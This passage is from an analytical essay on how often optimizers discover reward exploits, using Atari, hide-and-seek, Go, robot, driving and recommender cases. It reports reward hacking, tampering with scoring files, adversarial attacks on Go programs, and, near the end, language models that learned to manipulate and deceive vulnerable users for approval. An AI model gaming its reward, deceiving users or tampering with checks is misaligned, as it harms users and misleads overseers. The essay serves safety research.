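| 10⁻³ | 10³ | 63% |
| 10⁻³ | 10⁴ | 99.995% |

The depth of an exploit and the search budget can both be measured in bits. At p = 10⁻⁹, the exploit is 30 bits deep. A budget of 10⁸ trials supplies log₂ 10⁸, or 26.6 bits, and 10¹⁰ trials supply 33.2. When the budget is several bits short, each missing bit roughly halves the chance of success, so a shortfall of 3.3 bits leaves a chance of about one in ten. With a few bits to spare, success is almost certain.

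Each additional bit from trials requires doubling their number, but bits from knowledge don't have to get harder to obtain in this way. A hint that raises p from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻³ supplies 20 of the 30 bits, and a few thousand trials will probably supply the rest. Without the hint, the system would need a million times as many trials. For the routing system, such a hint might be a single driver's complaint that colleagues mark parcels as delivered too early.

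If a larger environment makes exploits a thousand times rarer, the search requires 10 more bits. The optimizer can make up for this with a thousand times as many trials or with a hint half as informative as the one above. Knowledge can also make exploits harder to find, since a system that begins by imitating careful human workers may be much less likely to try an exploit than one that acts at random.

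### Where the formula goes wrong

A single value of p can be very misleading when it is an average. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) analysed repeated attempts by language models at 128 mathematical problems. Success on each problem followed the formula, but average success across all the problems improved much more slowly, because a minority had tiny success rates and remained unsolved long after the others.

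The same would happen with exploits. Suppose that half of a company's deployments have an exploit with p = 10⁻³ and half have one with p = 10⁻⁹. With the average p of about 5 × 10⁻⁴, the formula predicts a hit in more than 99 percent of deployments after 10,000 trials. The correct figure is about 50 percent, and it rises to only 55 percent after 100 million trials.

Tests can also miss rare exploits. Schaeffer and colleagues note that a limited number of samples can't measure success rates smaller than one over that number. A designer who runs 10,000 tests without seeing an exploit can't tell whether p, the chance of the exploit per trial, is 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁹, since even at 10⁻⁵ the tests would miss it 90 percent of the time. Over 100 million trials in deployment, the exploit would occur about a thousand times if p is 10⁻⁵ and probably not at all if p is 10⁻⁹.

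The trials may also not be independent. If a system repeats nearly the same behaviour a thousand times before it varies anything, 10⁸ trials amount to only 10⁵ independent ones, and the 10 percent chance in the table falls to one in ten thousand. A policy that has settled into a routine can run for years without learning much about the alternatives.

Feedback usually makes exploits easier to find. Feedback on intermediate steps cuts the search for a ten-action exploit from trillions of guesses to a few thousand, and gradients can guide a search even more closely. Kwa and colleagues used a gradient-guided method to look for short texts that a reward model would overrate. After 1,000 iterations, it had produced a string with a probability of about e⁻¹³⁴⁰ under the language model, which blind sampling from that model would essentially never have produced. But the string was a weak exploit, because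 selecting high-scoring texts from ordinary samples would have gained far more reward for the same divergence from the language model.

Some trials end the search, for instance because the robot breaks or a supervisor notices something strange and shuts the system down. If each trial has probability p of finding the exploit and probability c of ending the search, the chance of finding the exploit is about p/(p+c), even with unlimited trials. With p at one in a billion and c at one in a million, that chance is about one in a thousand. This is the strongest argument that serious mistakes protect against reward hacking, but it requires trials that end the search to be much more common than trials that find the exploit.

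### Discovery and adoption

The formula gives the chance that an exploit occurs at least once, which is not enough for training to turn it into a habit. In the parcel example, the system that assigns parcels to drivers must send one to a driver who marks deliveries early, and the recorded time must be shorter than the system would otherwise expect. The learning algorithm must then attribute the shorter time to the choice of driver rather than to something else, such as light traffic that morning. Finally, the system must repeat the choice often enough for the learned preference to last.

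What a system learns from finding an exploit once can easily fade. Suppose one lucky trial raises the probability of a one-in-a-billion exploit to one in a million, and later updates, which concern other behaviour, halve the gain every 10,000 trials. The system then has only about a 1.4 percent chance of hitting the exploit again before the gain disappears. If the first trial had instead raised the probability to one in a thousand, the system could expect to hit the exploit about 14 more times even without further reinforcement, and each hit would raise the probability further. Whether the exploit disappears or becomes dominant therefore depends on how large the updates are and how long their effects last.

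Best-of-n sampling returns the highest-scoring output immediately, so finding an exploit once is enough to produce the bad behaviour, and the model doesn't have to adopt it first. But sampling has to find the exploit again each time. If each sample has a 10⁻³ chance of containing an exploit that always gets the top score, best-of-10 will return it about 1 percent of the time and best-of-1,000 about 63 percent of the time.

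Turner's argument about exploration depends on how adoption works in ordinary reinforcement learning. In the methods he discusses, reward strengthens whatever computation led to it. For example, a robot might put rubbish in a bin while a person presses a button to reward it. The robot could earn more by pressing the button itself. But if it has never pressed the button, or done anything that leads to pressing it, training has no such behaviour to strengthen, and the extra reward has no effect until the robot receives it.

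*Wireheading* means taking control of one's own reward signal. A reader's comment on *Towards deconfusing wireheading and reward maximization* says that training will reinforce policies that exploit a short circuit between action and reward "if they are instantiated", since credit can go only to behaviour that received feedback. Turner accepts that if the robot hit the button by accident early in training, it would become more likely to hit it again. He advises keeping the button out of reach until the robot can foresee the consequences.

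Premise 1 therefore holds for learners of this kind, but that doesn't mean they will miss most exploits. An agent that tries only a tiny fraction of its options may still run into an exploit close to its normal work, as the routing system does whenever it happens to pick the wrong driver. It is less likely to find one that lies further away, such as a button on the far side of the room.

### Evaluating actions that nobody has tried

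The main objection to Turner's argument is that some agents can plan. Such a *model-based planner*, like the one Jenner considered, can choose an exploit that training has never reinforced. It then adopts the exploit immediately, because it doesn't need to form a habit first.

In the formula, N now includes imagined trials, which take computing time but don't break hardware, so the danger of real mistakes no longer limits the search in the same way. Foresight also helps with safety, since an agent can avoid an action that it predicts would destroy it. But the same ability lets it recognize a rewarding action that no one has shown it.

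Imagined search can find an exploit only if the model contains it. If the routing system's model treats recorded delivery times as always accurate, no amount of planning inside the model will reveal the trick of marking deliveries early. Let r be the probability that the model represents the exploit well enough for a plan to use it. The chance of finding it by planning is r × (1 − (1−p)^N), which cannot exceed r. More computing brings this chance closer to r, but only better knowledge of the world raises r. A faulty model can also include exploits that don't exist in the real world, in which case the agent will discover the error when it acts.

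Turner expected to reach similar conclusions about many planners. He suspected that the deciding factor is how much of a system's computation is search at the moment of decision. The writer Gwern disagrees more broadly. *When is reward ever the optimization target* records his view that a wide range of reinforcement learning algorithms do make reward their target, and asks for proofs or experiments showing which ones.

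## Whether games yield exploits because they are small

Several of the original papers on well-known game exploits report how much their systems searched, and in each case it was a tiny fraction of what was possible. This counts against Premise 2, that games yield exploits because they are small enough to search thoroughly. If the premise were right, the exploits would have come from searches that covered most of the game.

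### The Q*bert bug

In the Atari game Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of platforms and completes a level by changing the colour of each one. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) used an *evolution strategy*, a simple method from the 1970s, to train neural networks to play Q*bert and seven other Atari games. In each round, the algorithm made 798 randomly altered copies of the current network, played one game with each copy, and moved the network towards a weighted average of the 50 highest-scoring copies. It used no feedback other than the game score.

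One run produced a network that completed the first level and then jumped from platform to platform in no obvious order. The game never moved on to the second level, but the platforms blinked and the score rose to nearly a million, for reasons the researchers could not explain. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) reports that the previous record was around 24,000 and that even the game's original developers, though they had worked on a different version, had not known about the bug.

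A full run took ten hours on 400 processors. The researchers saved each network after two hours or a billion frames, whichever came first, and none of the three Q*bert networks scored above 8,000 at that point. The full run therefore probably took several billion frames. At 60 frames per second, the rate given in the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), one billion frames is more than six months of continuous play.

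That is a lot of play, but the game has far more states. According to *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), the Atari console has 128 bytes of memory, or 1,024 bits, so a game can have at most 2¹⁰²⁴ states, or about 10³⁰⁸. This upper limit is very loose because most of those states never occur in play. Nelson (2021), in *Estimates for the Branching Factors of Atari Games*, counted the states that can occur in 103 games, stopping once each count passed a million. Q*bert has six actions, but the number of new states grew by only about 3 percent per frame, partly because the joystick has no effect during a jump. Even at that rate, the total passes a million after about six seconds of play and five billion after about 11. Growth must eventually slow because the memory is finite, but nobody appears to have counted the states of the whole game. Laidlaw and colleagues listed every state of some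 Atari games, but only for episodes of up to 200 steps, while the Q*bert agent could play for 25,000.

The results also do not look like those of a thorough search. Only one of the three long runs found the bug. Three equally long runs with a different evolution strategy never averaged more than 12,775 points. The successful network triggered the bug in only 8 of 30 test games, which had slightly different starting conditions. People had also played Q*bert for decades without noticing the bug.

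A second Q*bert strategy may not have needed a bug. The agent repeatedly lured an enemy into following it off the edge of the pyramid. Chrabaszcz and colleagues write that the agent lost a life each time but earned enough points to win one back, whereas Lehman and colleagues write that the game failed to count the death. If the first-hand account from Chrabaszcz and colleagues is right, the game was working as programmed and its scoring made the trade worthwhile.

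### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained agents to play hide-and-seek in a physics simulator. After a preparation period, the hiders earned 1 point per step if they were all out of sight and lost 1 otherwise, and the seekers got the opposite. The arena contained walls, movable boxes and ramps. The agents could grab objects or lock them in place, but they got no points specifically for using them.

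After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters out of boxes. Another 75 million games later, the seekers were using ramps to get in, and the hiders soon learned to lock the ramps at the edge of the arena. The researchers expected the contest to end there. But after 380 million games in total, the seekers learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the shelter. The simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground, so a seeker could stand on a box, grip it and move the box along too.

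The box-riding seekers did find the hiders, so their behaviour counts as an exploit only if the designers also wanted the agents to move in a physically realistic way. Baker and colleagues list it among the unwanted behaviours. They also list hiders fleeing the arena behind boxes, although the game took away 10 points for going too far outside.

At 240 steps per game, 380 million games come to about 91 billion steps. The arena was 18 metres by 18 metres, and the smallest version of the game had two agents, three boxes and two ramps. If we record only which one-metre square each of the seven occupies, there are 324⁷ possible arrangements, or about 4 × 10¹⁷. That is roughly four million arrangements for every step of training, without counting walls, speeds, directions or locks.

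When the researchers simplified the environment by reducing the random variation between games, fewer of the successive strategies appeared. Premise 2 would suggest the opposite, although the comparison covered all strategies, not just exploits.

Another experiment in the same paper gives the size argument more support. In it, agents earned reward for reaching states they had rarely visited. They moved the boxes a lot when the reward tracked only the boxes' positions, but much less when it also tracked rotation and speed, or everything the agents could observe. Size does seem to hinder a system that explores for novelty. The hide-and-seek agents had more useful guidance because their opponents kept changing which uses of the objects earned reward.

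### Creatures that fall over

Lehman and colleagues collected stories from researchers who breed programs, simulated animals and robots by repeatedly copying and altering the ones that score best. In one of the earliest, from 1994, Karl Sims evolved creatures made of blocks and the networks that controlled their joints. He scored them by their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds, hoping they would learn to walk or crawl. Instead, they became tall and rigid and fell over, which gave them a high speed while they fell. Some also somersaulted to keep moving.

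The account doesn't give the number of creatures Sims bred before this happened. But the sizes of the blocks and the settings of the networks could vary continuously, so he could not have tried every design. Falling was easier to find than walking because a tall body falls over with little or no control, whereas walking requires several joints to move in the right order.

Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici found a similar imbalance in real two-wheeled robots, which they evolved to drive towards a light. The textbook solution is to steer gently left and right, but many of the robots spun their way to the light instead. Spinning took up a very large part of the space of possible designs, while the textbook solution took up a tiny part. Spinning was a good solution, and in some ways a better one, but an exploit that took up as much of that space would be just as easy to find.

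An even quicker discovery came from a 1997 project by Robert Feldt, who was evolving software to stop aircraft smoothly as they landed on a carrier. He expected to need many generations, but nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once. The software applied a force so large that the simulator could not store the number and sometimes recorded it as zero, which counted as a very gentle landing.

In two experiments with evolved creatures, changing the score changed the exploits while the range of possible creatures stayed the same. Sims got rid of the falling exploit by letting each creature settle before he measured its speed. Peter Krcah, who was evolving creatures to jump, first scored them by how high their centre of gravity rose, and some grew into tall towers that didn't move. He then scored them by how far their lowest block rose, and some tipped over and swung their feet into the air,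 scoring almost ten times as well as before.

One game in the collection, five-in-a-row, was played on an infinite board. In 1997, students at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs in a tournament of this game. One program, a neural network trained by simulated evolution, learned to open with a move extremely far away. Its opponents' programs enlarged their stored copies of the board to include the move, ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited the match. No program can search an infinite board thoroughly, and this exploit would not have existed on an ordinary small board.

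### Go as a large game with an exact reward

In a 2025 online discussion, one participant drew the opposite lesson from games. They argued that reinforcement learning succeeded in games such as Go because it is easy to give them a reward that nobody can hack, so developers could let a program play itself as many times as they liked without worrying about what it would learn. Another participant thought it succeeded because existing algorithms could handle these games, which didn't require learning from little data in an open-ended setting. Both explanations could be true. But if games are hackable because they are small, it is odd that Go, one of the largest, is the standard example of a game with a sound reward.

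A Go board has 361 points, each of which can be empty, black or white, so there are at most 3³⁶¹ arrangements, or about 10¹⁷². There are many more possible games. *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* (2019) cites estimates of 10⁵⁷⁵ to 10⁶²⁰, compared with about 10¹²⁰ for chess. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned Go from 21 million games against itself, played in 34 hours, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). Its only reward was the result of each game.

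The rules of Go define exactly who has won, and AlphaZero's designers wanted a program that wins under those rules. The proxy reward was therefore the same as the true reward, with no gap to exploit, so more search could only make the program better at what its designers wanted.

An exact reward doesn't guarantee good play in every position. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes attackers trained to beat KataGo, another program that plays far better than any human. One attacker exploited KataGo's poor handling of stones that form a ring, and could win even when KataGo examined up to ten million positions per move. One of the researchers learned to carry out the attack by hand and beat several superhuman programs with it. KataGo's developer added examples of such attacks to its training, but *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a new variant still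 won 56 percent of its games against the updated program, so the training clearly hadn't covered the whole of Go.

These attackers won their games, which is what the researchers wanted, so this wasn't reward hacking. But if someone wanted a good all-round Go player and trained it to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, the ring attack would be an exploit, because it would earn a high win rate without the broad skill that the win rate was supposed to measure. The board and the rules would be the same, and only the relation between the proxy reward and the true reward would have changed.

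| Game | Amount of search | Number of possibilities | Was the score what the designer wanted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q*bert | probably several billion frames | at most 10³⁰⁸ states | no |
| Hide-and-seek | 91 billion steps | at least 4 × 10¹⁷ arrangements | only if the physics was realistic |
| Five-in-a-row without edges | not reported | infinite | only if opponents' programs kept running |
| Go (AlphaZero) | 21 million games | up to 10¹⁷² positions | yes |

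The figures in the third column are not directly comparable, because the Q*bert figure counts memory patterns that never occur and the hide-and-seek figure leaves out most of the detail. Still, nothing in them suggests that the games with exploits are the ones small enough to search.

Pong is a closer comparison, because Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained networks to play it with the same algorithm and on the same console as Q*bert. Their best Pong network scored the maximum of 21 points in every test game, and they describe no exploit. The whole aim of Pong is to outscore the opponent, so a network that raises its score is also playing better.

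### A better version of premise 2

Each system that found these exploits searched only part of its environment. In all of these environments, a trial took few resources and a failed one did no lasting harm. The Q*bert agent could die any number of times, and the hide-and-seek agents played 132 million games in the first 34 hours of training. In most cases, the score also rewarded partial success, as the targets in CoastRunners did. For example, a creature that leaned slightly further before falling could score slightly better than its parent.

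Many of the exploits also depended on code that nobody had secured against this kind of search. Lehman and colleagues describe an example from outside games, in which an algorithm was evolving repairs for faulty software. It scored each candidate repair by comparing the repaired program's output with correct answers stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files, and the scoring program then gave every candidate perfect marks.

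Premise 2 would be more accurate if it said that games yield exploits because trials in them take little effort and can be repeated, because their scores often reward partial success, and because their code is unguarded. None of these conditions is unique to simulations. Adrian Thompson, for example, could reconfigure and test a physical chip thousands of times. He used it to evolve a circuit that would tell two signals apart, and after 5,000 generations it did so perfectly. But the circuit worked only at the temperature of his laboratory and relied on manufacturing quirks of that particular chip, so the score left out something important for anyone who wanted a circuit for general use.

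In defense of the original premise, effective size may well matter more than the raw number of states, and Q*bert's may well be small because most frames involve no real choice. The algorithm made at most a few thousand updates of 798 games each, or a few million games in total, and this was enough to find the bug in one run. But nobody has measured the effective size of the whole game, and we can't infer that it is small just because it is a game. Smaller programs also tend to run faster, so each trial takes less compute, but trials took little compute in hide-and-seek too, despite its size.

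### Failed searches rarely make the list

These cases are also a biased sample. Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on mailing lists for researchers in simulated evolution, received 90 submissions, and chose 32 for a "greatest hits" collection. *Specification gaming examples in AI* introduces the best-known list of this kind, which gathers cases from earlier lists and invites readers to send in more. The list is meant for behaviours that are clearly hacks rather than just poor solutions. Neither collection counts the experiments in which a system had a flawed reward but never found a way to exploit it.

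Such lists can prove that exploits occur, but not how often. They may also undercount them. Lehman and colleagues say that most of these surprises are never published, because researchers see them as a nuisance, fix the bug and rerun the experiment.

The lists are also a poor guide to whether games are more prone to exploits than deployed systems. Suppose researchers run 10,000 experiments in games and 1 percent produce an exploit, while companies deploy 100 systems and 10 percent produce one. If every case is published, a list will contain 100 examples from games and 10 from deployment, even though the deployed systems were ten times as likely to produce an exploit. If companies keep some failures private, the list will be skewed even further toward games.

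A study that reports every run, including the uneventful ones, would help. Chrabaszcz and colleagues come fairly close, because they chose their eight games to represent different levels of difficulty rather than to look for exploits. They ran their algorithm three times on each game, and only one of the 24 long runs found the million-point bug. In Space Invaders and Alien, the best networks concentrated on unusually valuable targets, sometimes at the expense of the game's main aim. In Seaquest, where the player commands a submarine, most runs settled into a routine that scored much less, in which the submarine dived to the bottom, fired left and right, and ran out of oxygen.

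## Whether deployments are too large and costly to search

Premise 3 is that open-world deployments have far more states than anyone can practically run trials for. This relies partly on failures being harder to recover from in deployment than in games. A game of Seaquest can restart immediately after the submarine runs out of oxygen, but a robot that breaks its wrist needs a repair. The premise therefore needs separate tests for robots, vehicles and recommenders.

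### Obstacles to learning outside a simulator

The best case for the premise comes from researchers who wanted reinforcement learning to succeed. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) lists nine obstacles to using it in practical systems, several of which limit the number of trials. Good simulators are rare, and often only one copy of the system exists, so the agent can't practise in thousands of copies at once. Every exploratory action has real consequences, so the agent must behave acceptably while it is still learning. It can therefore vary its behaviour only a little, and its records may cover very few of the possible states.

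Many of these systems are also slow. Some act once an hour and others once every few months, and in online advertising or drug therapy the reward may arrive months after the decision. An hourly controller makes 8,760 decisions a year. If one in a million possible decisions were an exploit and the controller chose at random, it would have less than a 1 percent chance of finding one that year.

Safety limits restrict the search further. A designer can tell the agent to maximize reward while keeping a quantity such as contact force or temperature below a set limit, which rules out every exploit that would exceed it. But Dulac-Arnold and colleagues note that operators often take safety constraints for granted and never write them down, and an unwritten limit doesn't restrain the agent. Violations are also rare in past records, so the agent has few examples of what to avoid.

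Because live practice is so restricted, many systems learn from logs. The first policy trains on records of whatever controlled the system before, such as human operators or an older program. The owners usually require a minimum level of performance before they let this policy run. Once it has run for a while, its own records train the next policy. Old records become less useful for judging a new policy as its behaviour differs more from the behaviour they recorded, which gives developers a reason to change it in small steps. An exploit that nobody has used may therefore stay undiscovered for a long time.

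However, a log can already contain exploits. If drivers mark one parcel in 10,000 as delivered too early, a log of a million deliveries contains about 100 examples. A system trained on the log can learn this exploit without running any trials of its own.

Later work has not removed these obstacles. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2020) tested algorithms against several of them and found that the amount of reward lost while learning on a live system depends heavily on the algorithm. One algorithm lost almost ten times as much as another, but was much steadier afterwards. *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025) still reports that most algorithms need millions of interactions, which take too long on real machines and wear them out. But since 2019, developers have found ways to need fewer real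 trials or to run the trials somewhere else.

### Robots that practise on real hardware

*RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the company Physical Intelligence, describes a robot that learns delicate jobs within hours. The jobs were driving a small screw, fastening a zip tie, plugging in a charger and plugging in an Ethernet cable. The researchers started with a *vision-language-action model*, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The model had already learned from images, text and human demonstrations. After one to ten hours of extra demonstrations for each job, they froze it and trained a small network to adjust its movements by trial and error.

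This last stage took 400 to 1,000 episodes per job, or about 15 minutes to five hours of robot data, not counting resets and other overhead. It focused on the hardest part of each job, which lasts 5 to 20 seconds. On a difficult screw task, the success rate rose from 20 to 65 percent.

A thousand trials would be far too few for a blind search. The robot sets 14 numbers 50 times a second, so even a five-second attempt involves 3,500 numbers. The method works because the search stays close to movements that the large model already produces. Training rewards the small network for actions that are predicted to succeed, and subtracts a penalty that grows with the squared distance from the large model's output. When Xu and colleagues removed components one at a time, removing this penalty hurt performance most.

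Even this narrow search found a movement that no demonstrator had used. When the large model plugged in the Ethernet cable, it often approached the port, backed off and tried again. After training, if the first attempt failed, the robot kept pressing and wiggled the connector slightly until it went in. The wiggle was a good solution, but the search could have found an exploit equally close to the robot's normal movements just as quickly. The penalty would discourage an exploit that required very different behaviour, such as blocking the supervisor's view.

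Premise 3 therefore holds for most of what a robot could do, but not for small variations on what it already does. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) shows how ordinary work can lead a robot to an exploit. In one of its tasks, a simulated arm has to reach a target that changes position between episodes. In one fixed region of space, the arm can also tamper with its own reward, as if by holding down a button. Random movements are very unlikely to reveal this, but the learner consistently discovered it once a target happened to fall inside the region. If the region covered 1 percent of possible target positions, the chance of at least one such target in 500 episodes would be over 99 percent.

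The experimenters planted the exploit deliberately, so the experiment can't show how common such regions are in real workplaces. Evidence from real hardware is weaker still. Thompson's evolved chip relied on the quirks of one piece of silicon, but it came from thousands of quick, harmless tests, which a robot arm can't run. In *RL Token*, Xu and colleagues report no case in which the robot earned reward for a job it hadn't done. A person watched each attempt and marked it as a success or a failure, so an exploit would have had to fool that person, for instance with a connector that looked secure but was loose.

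That level of supervision takes a lot of human work. Xu and colleagues suggest that reward models could take over some of it, which would allow more trials but might also make the reward easier to fool. *World-Gymnast* (2026) trains its policy entirely off the robot, inside a *world model*, a network trained on real videos to predict what the cameras would show after each action. A vision-language model then judges the result. A policy trained this way can exploit mistakes in either network. If the world model wrongly predicts that a cup will stick to the gripper, the trick will fail with a real cup. But if the judge mistakes a half-closed drawer for a closed one, the real robot may leave drawers half closed as well.

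There is no standard way yet to measure how easily a robot can fool such judges. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of methods for scoring robot behaviour, says that reward hacking is well studied for language models, but that for robots, the developers of each reward model report its resistance to hacking themselves. The survey proposes scoring each policy twice, once with the judge used in training and once with a panel of judges it has never encountered. A policy that has really improved should do well with both. The survey also warns that some methods for detecting failures are reliable for a fixed policy but become less so once a policy trains against the detector.

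### Vehicles that practise in simulators

Trial and error is far more dangerous on public roads than on a workbench. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) cites an average of about 829,000 km per police-reported crash for American drivers. The paper's system trained for 1.6 billion km in simulation. Over that distance on real roads, a learner as safe as the average driver would have had about 1,900 such crashes, and a beginner would have had many more.

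All of this driving took place in GIGAFLOW, a simulator built by researchers at Apple. A single policy controls all the cars, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians and learns from all their experience. This is a form of *self-play*, in which a system practises with copies of itself. The simulator ran 38,400 worlds at once on one machine with eight graphics processors, and covered 7.2 million km an hour for less than $5 per million km. The full training run covered 9,500 years of driving in under ten days and, at that price, would have cost less than $8,000. A real car driving nonstop at the same average speed would cover about 470 km a day, compared with about 170 million km in the simulator.

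Simulators therefore restore the easily repeated trials that made games so easy to exploit. A limit on the number of road trials doesn't prevent a car from learning exploits in a simulator beforehand. Whether such an exploit still works on the road depends on which part of the simulation it relies on.

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) give an example of each kind in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*. They trained policies on a detailed map of Tartu, the Estonian city where they hope to use them in a real car. In early experiments, the simulated cars exploited a fault in the simulator, which put no limit on tyre grip, and took sharp bends faster than any real car could. The trick would fail on a real road, where the car would run wide, but it could still cause a crash. After the researchers added a friction limit, cars that entered a bend too fast ran wide in the simulator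 too.

The other exploit concerned the reward. The simulator represented a red light as a coloured line across the lane entering the junction, and took away reward from any car that crossed it. But the line didn't extend across the oncoming lane, so some cars learned to swerve into that lane, go around the line and enter the junction without a penalty. A real car could make the same manoeuvre, because real roads have oncoming lanes too and the exploit doesn't depend on impossible physics.

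Sisask and colleagues also tested the trained policy in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator with different maps and its own rule for red lights. The policy still went around the line, as it had learned to do in training, even though CARLA counted this as a violation and it brought no benefit. The researchers inspected 110 red-light violations and attributed about 16 percent to this trick. Most of the rest seem to have come from a difference in how the two simulators treat cars that have already crossed the line when the light changes. The researchers looked only at violations, so the figure doesn't show how often the policy used the trick when it met a red light.

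Randomizing the simulator works much better against exploits that depend on exact physics than against exploits that depend on how the simulator detects a violation. Sisask and colleagues gave each car slightly different friction, steering and acceleration, and hid these settings from the policy. Without the variation in steering and acceleration, their policies made no meaningful progress in CARLA. Developers who want a policy to work on a real car therefore have a strong reason to vary the physics. Doing so also makes a trick that requires one exact level of grip fail in most episodes. But every car in Tartu faced red-light lines of the same shape, so this randomization did not protect against driving around them. Sisask and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for driving through a junction while its light is red.

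Self-play can also make a policy depend on other drivers cooperating. The researchers set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road that should have given way. The cars never collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59 percent of cases. Two copies of the same policy can settle on that convention, but a human driver with right of way may not slow down. *SPACeR* (2025) says more generally that drivers trained by self-play to maximize reward may behave unpredictably around people. It adds a reward for human-like driving, and Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, add a small amount of human data for a similar purpose.

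GIGAFLOW's developers found that this much practice tests a simulator thoroughly. Rounding errors had left gaps less than a millimetre wide in the road surface of some of their maps. When a car's corner landed in a gap, the program recorded the car as having left the road. As the policies improved, rare bugs like this caused most of the remaining recorded failures. The team repeatedly trained new policies, watched videos of their failures and fixed the bugs. The gaps penalized good driving, so they weren't exploits, but the search could have found a bug that rewarded bad driving just as easily.

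Scores can be faulty as well. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues point out that nuPlan, a common test of driving software, doesn't penalize red-light violations and strongly rewards progress, so running a red light can raise a policy's score. They didn't train on that score, but a policy trained on it could learn to run red lights, and nothing about real roads would prevent that.

A simulator can only reveal exploits that depend on something it contains, just as a planner can only find exploits that its world model represents. GIGAFLOW had eight synthetic maps with 136 km of road in total, and it gave the policy positions and speeds instead of camera images, so an exploit that relied on misreading a road sign could not have appeared. More realistic simulators would allow more such exploits, but they run more slowly. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes this trade-off. It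 trains on simulated camera views and replaces reinforcement learning with a form of imitation to reduce the practice needed. Premise 3 is therefore somewhat more plausible when an exploit depends on details that take a lot of computation to simulate.

The evidence for reward hacking by simulated cars is fairly good, since Sisask and colleagues can explain exactly why the red-light trick earns more reward, but it is limited to one research group's small models. GIGAFLOW's policy committed very few red-light violations in the same tests, although Sisask and colleagues believe their rules for lights were very similar to GIGAFLOW's. Neither team used its policy to drive a real car, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say that claims about the physical world need further work on transfer.

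### Recommenders and their users

A video recommender can't physically damage itself during a trial, and its users provide the trials. If ten million people each see 20 suggestions a day, the system gets 200 million trials, most of them with feedback within minutes. A bad suggestion rarely ends the search, because the user scrolls past it. The difficulty of running trials therefore offers almost no protection against reward hacking. A suggestion may seriously harm a user, but that doesn't reduce the number of trials the system can run unless the company notices the harm and changes something.

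Dulac-Arnold and colleagues give two reasons to think recommenders still face a large environment. The number of possible suggestions is huge, and the system can't observe a user's state of mind. But they say that millions of related actions are much easier to learn about than a few hundred unrelated ones. What a recommender learns about alarming titles from one video can be applied to others, just as the parcel trick can be reused at other addresses.

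Short horizons protect recommenders more than size does. Suppose a system with a million videos learns only from whether the user clicks on the next suggestion. With 200 million suggestions a day, it can show each video 200 times on average, so it will soon learn which misleading thumbnails work. It won't learn to show a dull video now to make the user more likely to binge later, because the dull video earns no credit for later clicks. If the system instead learned from pairs of suggestions, there would be a trillion ordered pairs, and showing each one once would take about 27 years. The system could search faster by generalizing between similar videos, but plans that unfold over months would still be hard to find by chance.

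The system's limited range of actions also helps. It can choose from a catalogue, but it can't write a personal message to the user or edit the record of clicks, so the exploits available to it are mostly suggestions that people click on and later regret.

Interconnects names YouTube and Facebook as early adopters of reinforcement learning. YouTube used a variant of REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes actions more likely when reward follows them, and Facebook built a reinforcement learning platform called Horizon. Lambert notes that YouTube's system launched around the time of troubling searches connected with YouTube Kids in 2018, but he doesn't show that one caused the other. He argues that recommenders will find exploits because they get feedback quickly, but he gives no measured example. The evidence that recommenders in the narrow sense actually hack their rewards is therefore thin, even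 though they fit premise 3 worst.

| | Trials per day | Cost or danger of a trial | Range of actions | Where training happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | roughly 500 to 2,000 attempts per robot | wear, breakage and a supervisor's time | small changes to movements it already knows | on the robot, after pretraining |
| Vehicle | about 170 million km simulated, or 470 km for one real car | under $5 per million km simulated, possible deaths on the road | steering and speed | in a simulator |
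| Recommender | 200 million suggestions for ten million users | almost nothing for the company, possible harm to the user | items in a catalogue | on users' responses, live or from logs |

The estimate for the robot comes from the Ethernet experiment, where collecting five minutes of data on the hardest part took about 40 minutes. If each attempt lasts 5 to 20 seconds and the robot works around the clock, that rate gives roughly 500 to 2,000 attempts a day.

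When real trials are scarce, developers look for substitutes, which often introduce a new proxy. Robot developers train models to judge success because human supervisors are slow. Car developers write simulators because crashes are dangerous, and the simulators' rules for red lights may have gaps. A recommender's designers may want users to be satisfied months from now, but they can measure clicks today. In each case, the difficulty of getting real feedback, which premise 3 relies on, encourages developers to adopt a reward that is quicker to collect and may be easier to exploit.

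### Assistants trained on user feedback

A chat assistant that learns from its users' ratings can get as many trials as a recommender system, and it has a much wider range of actions because it can write anything. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) used reinforcement learning to train language models on feedback from simulated users, in settings that resembled practical uses of an assistant. The models reliably learned extreme ways of winning approval, including manipulation and deception.

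Even when only 2 percent of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to recognize and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. This exploit is hard to find by chance because the model has to try a manipulative reply on the right person. If the model tries such a reply in one conversation out of 10,000, and one user in 50 responds well to it, the exploit succeeds once in 500,000 conversations. A test of 1,000 conversations would almost certainly miss it, but a service with ten million rated conversations a day would record about 20 successes daily.

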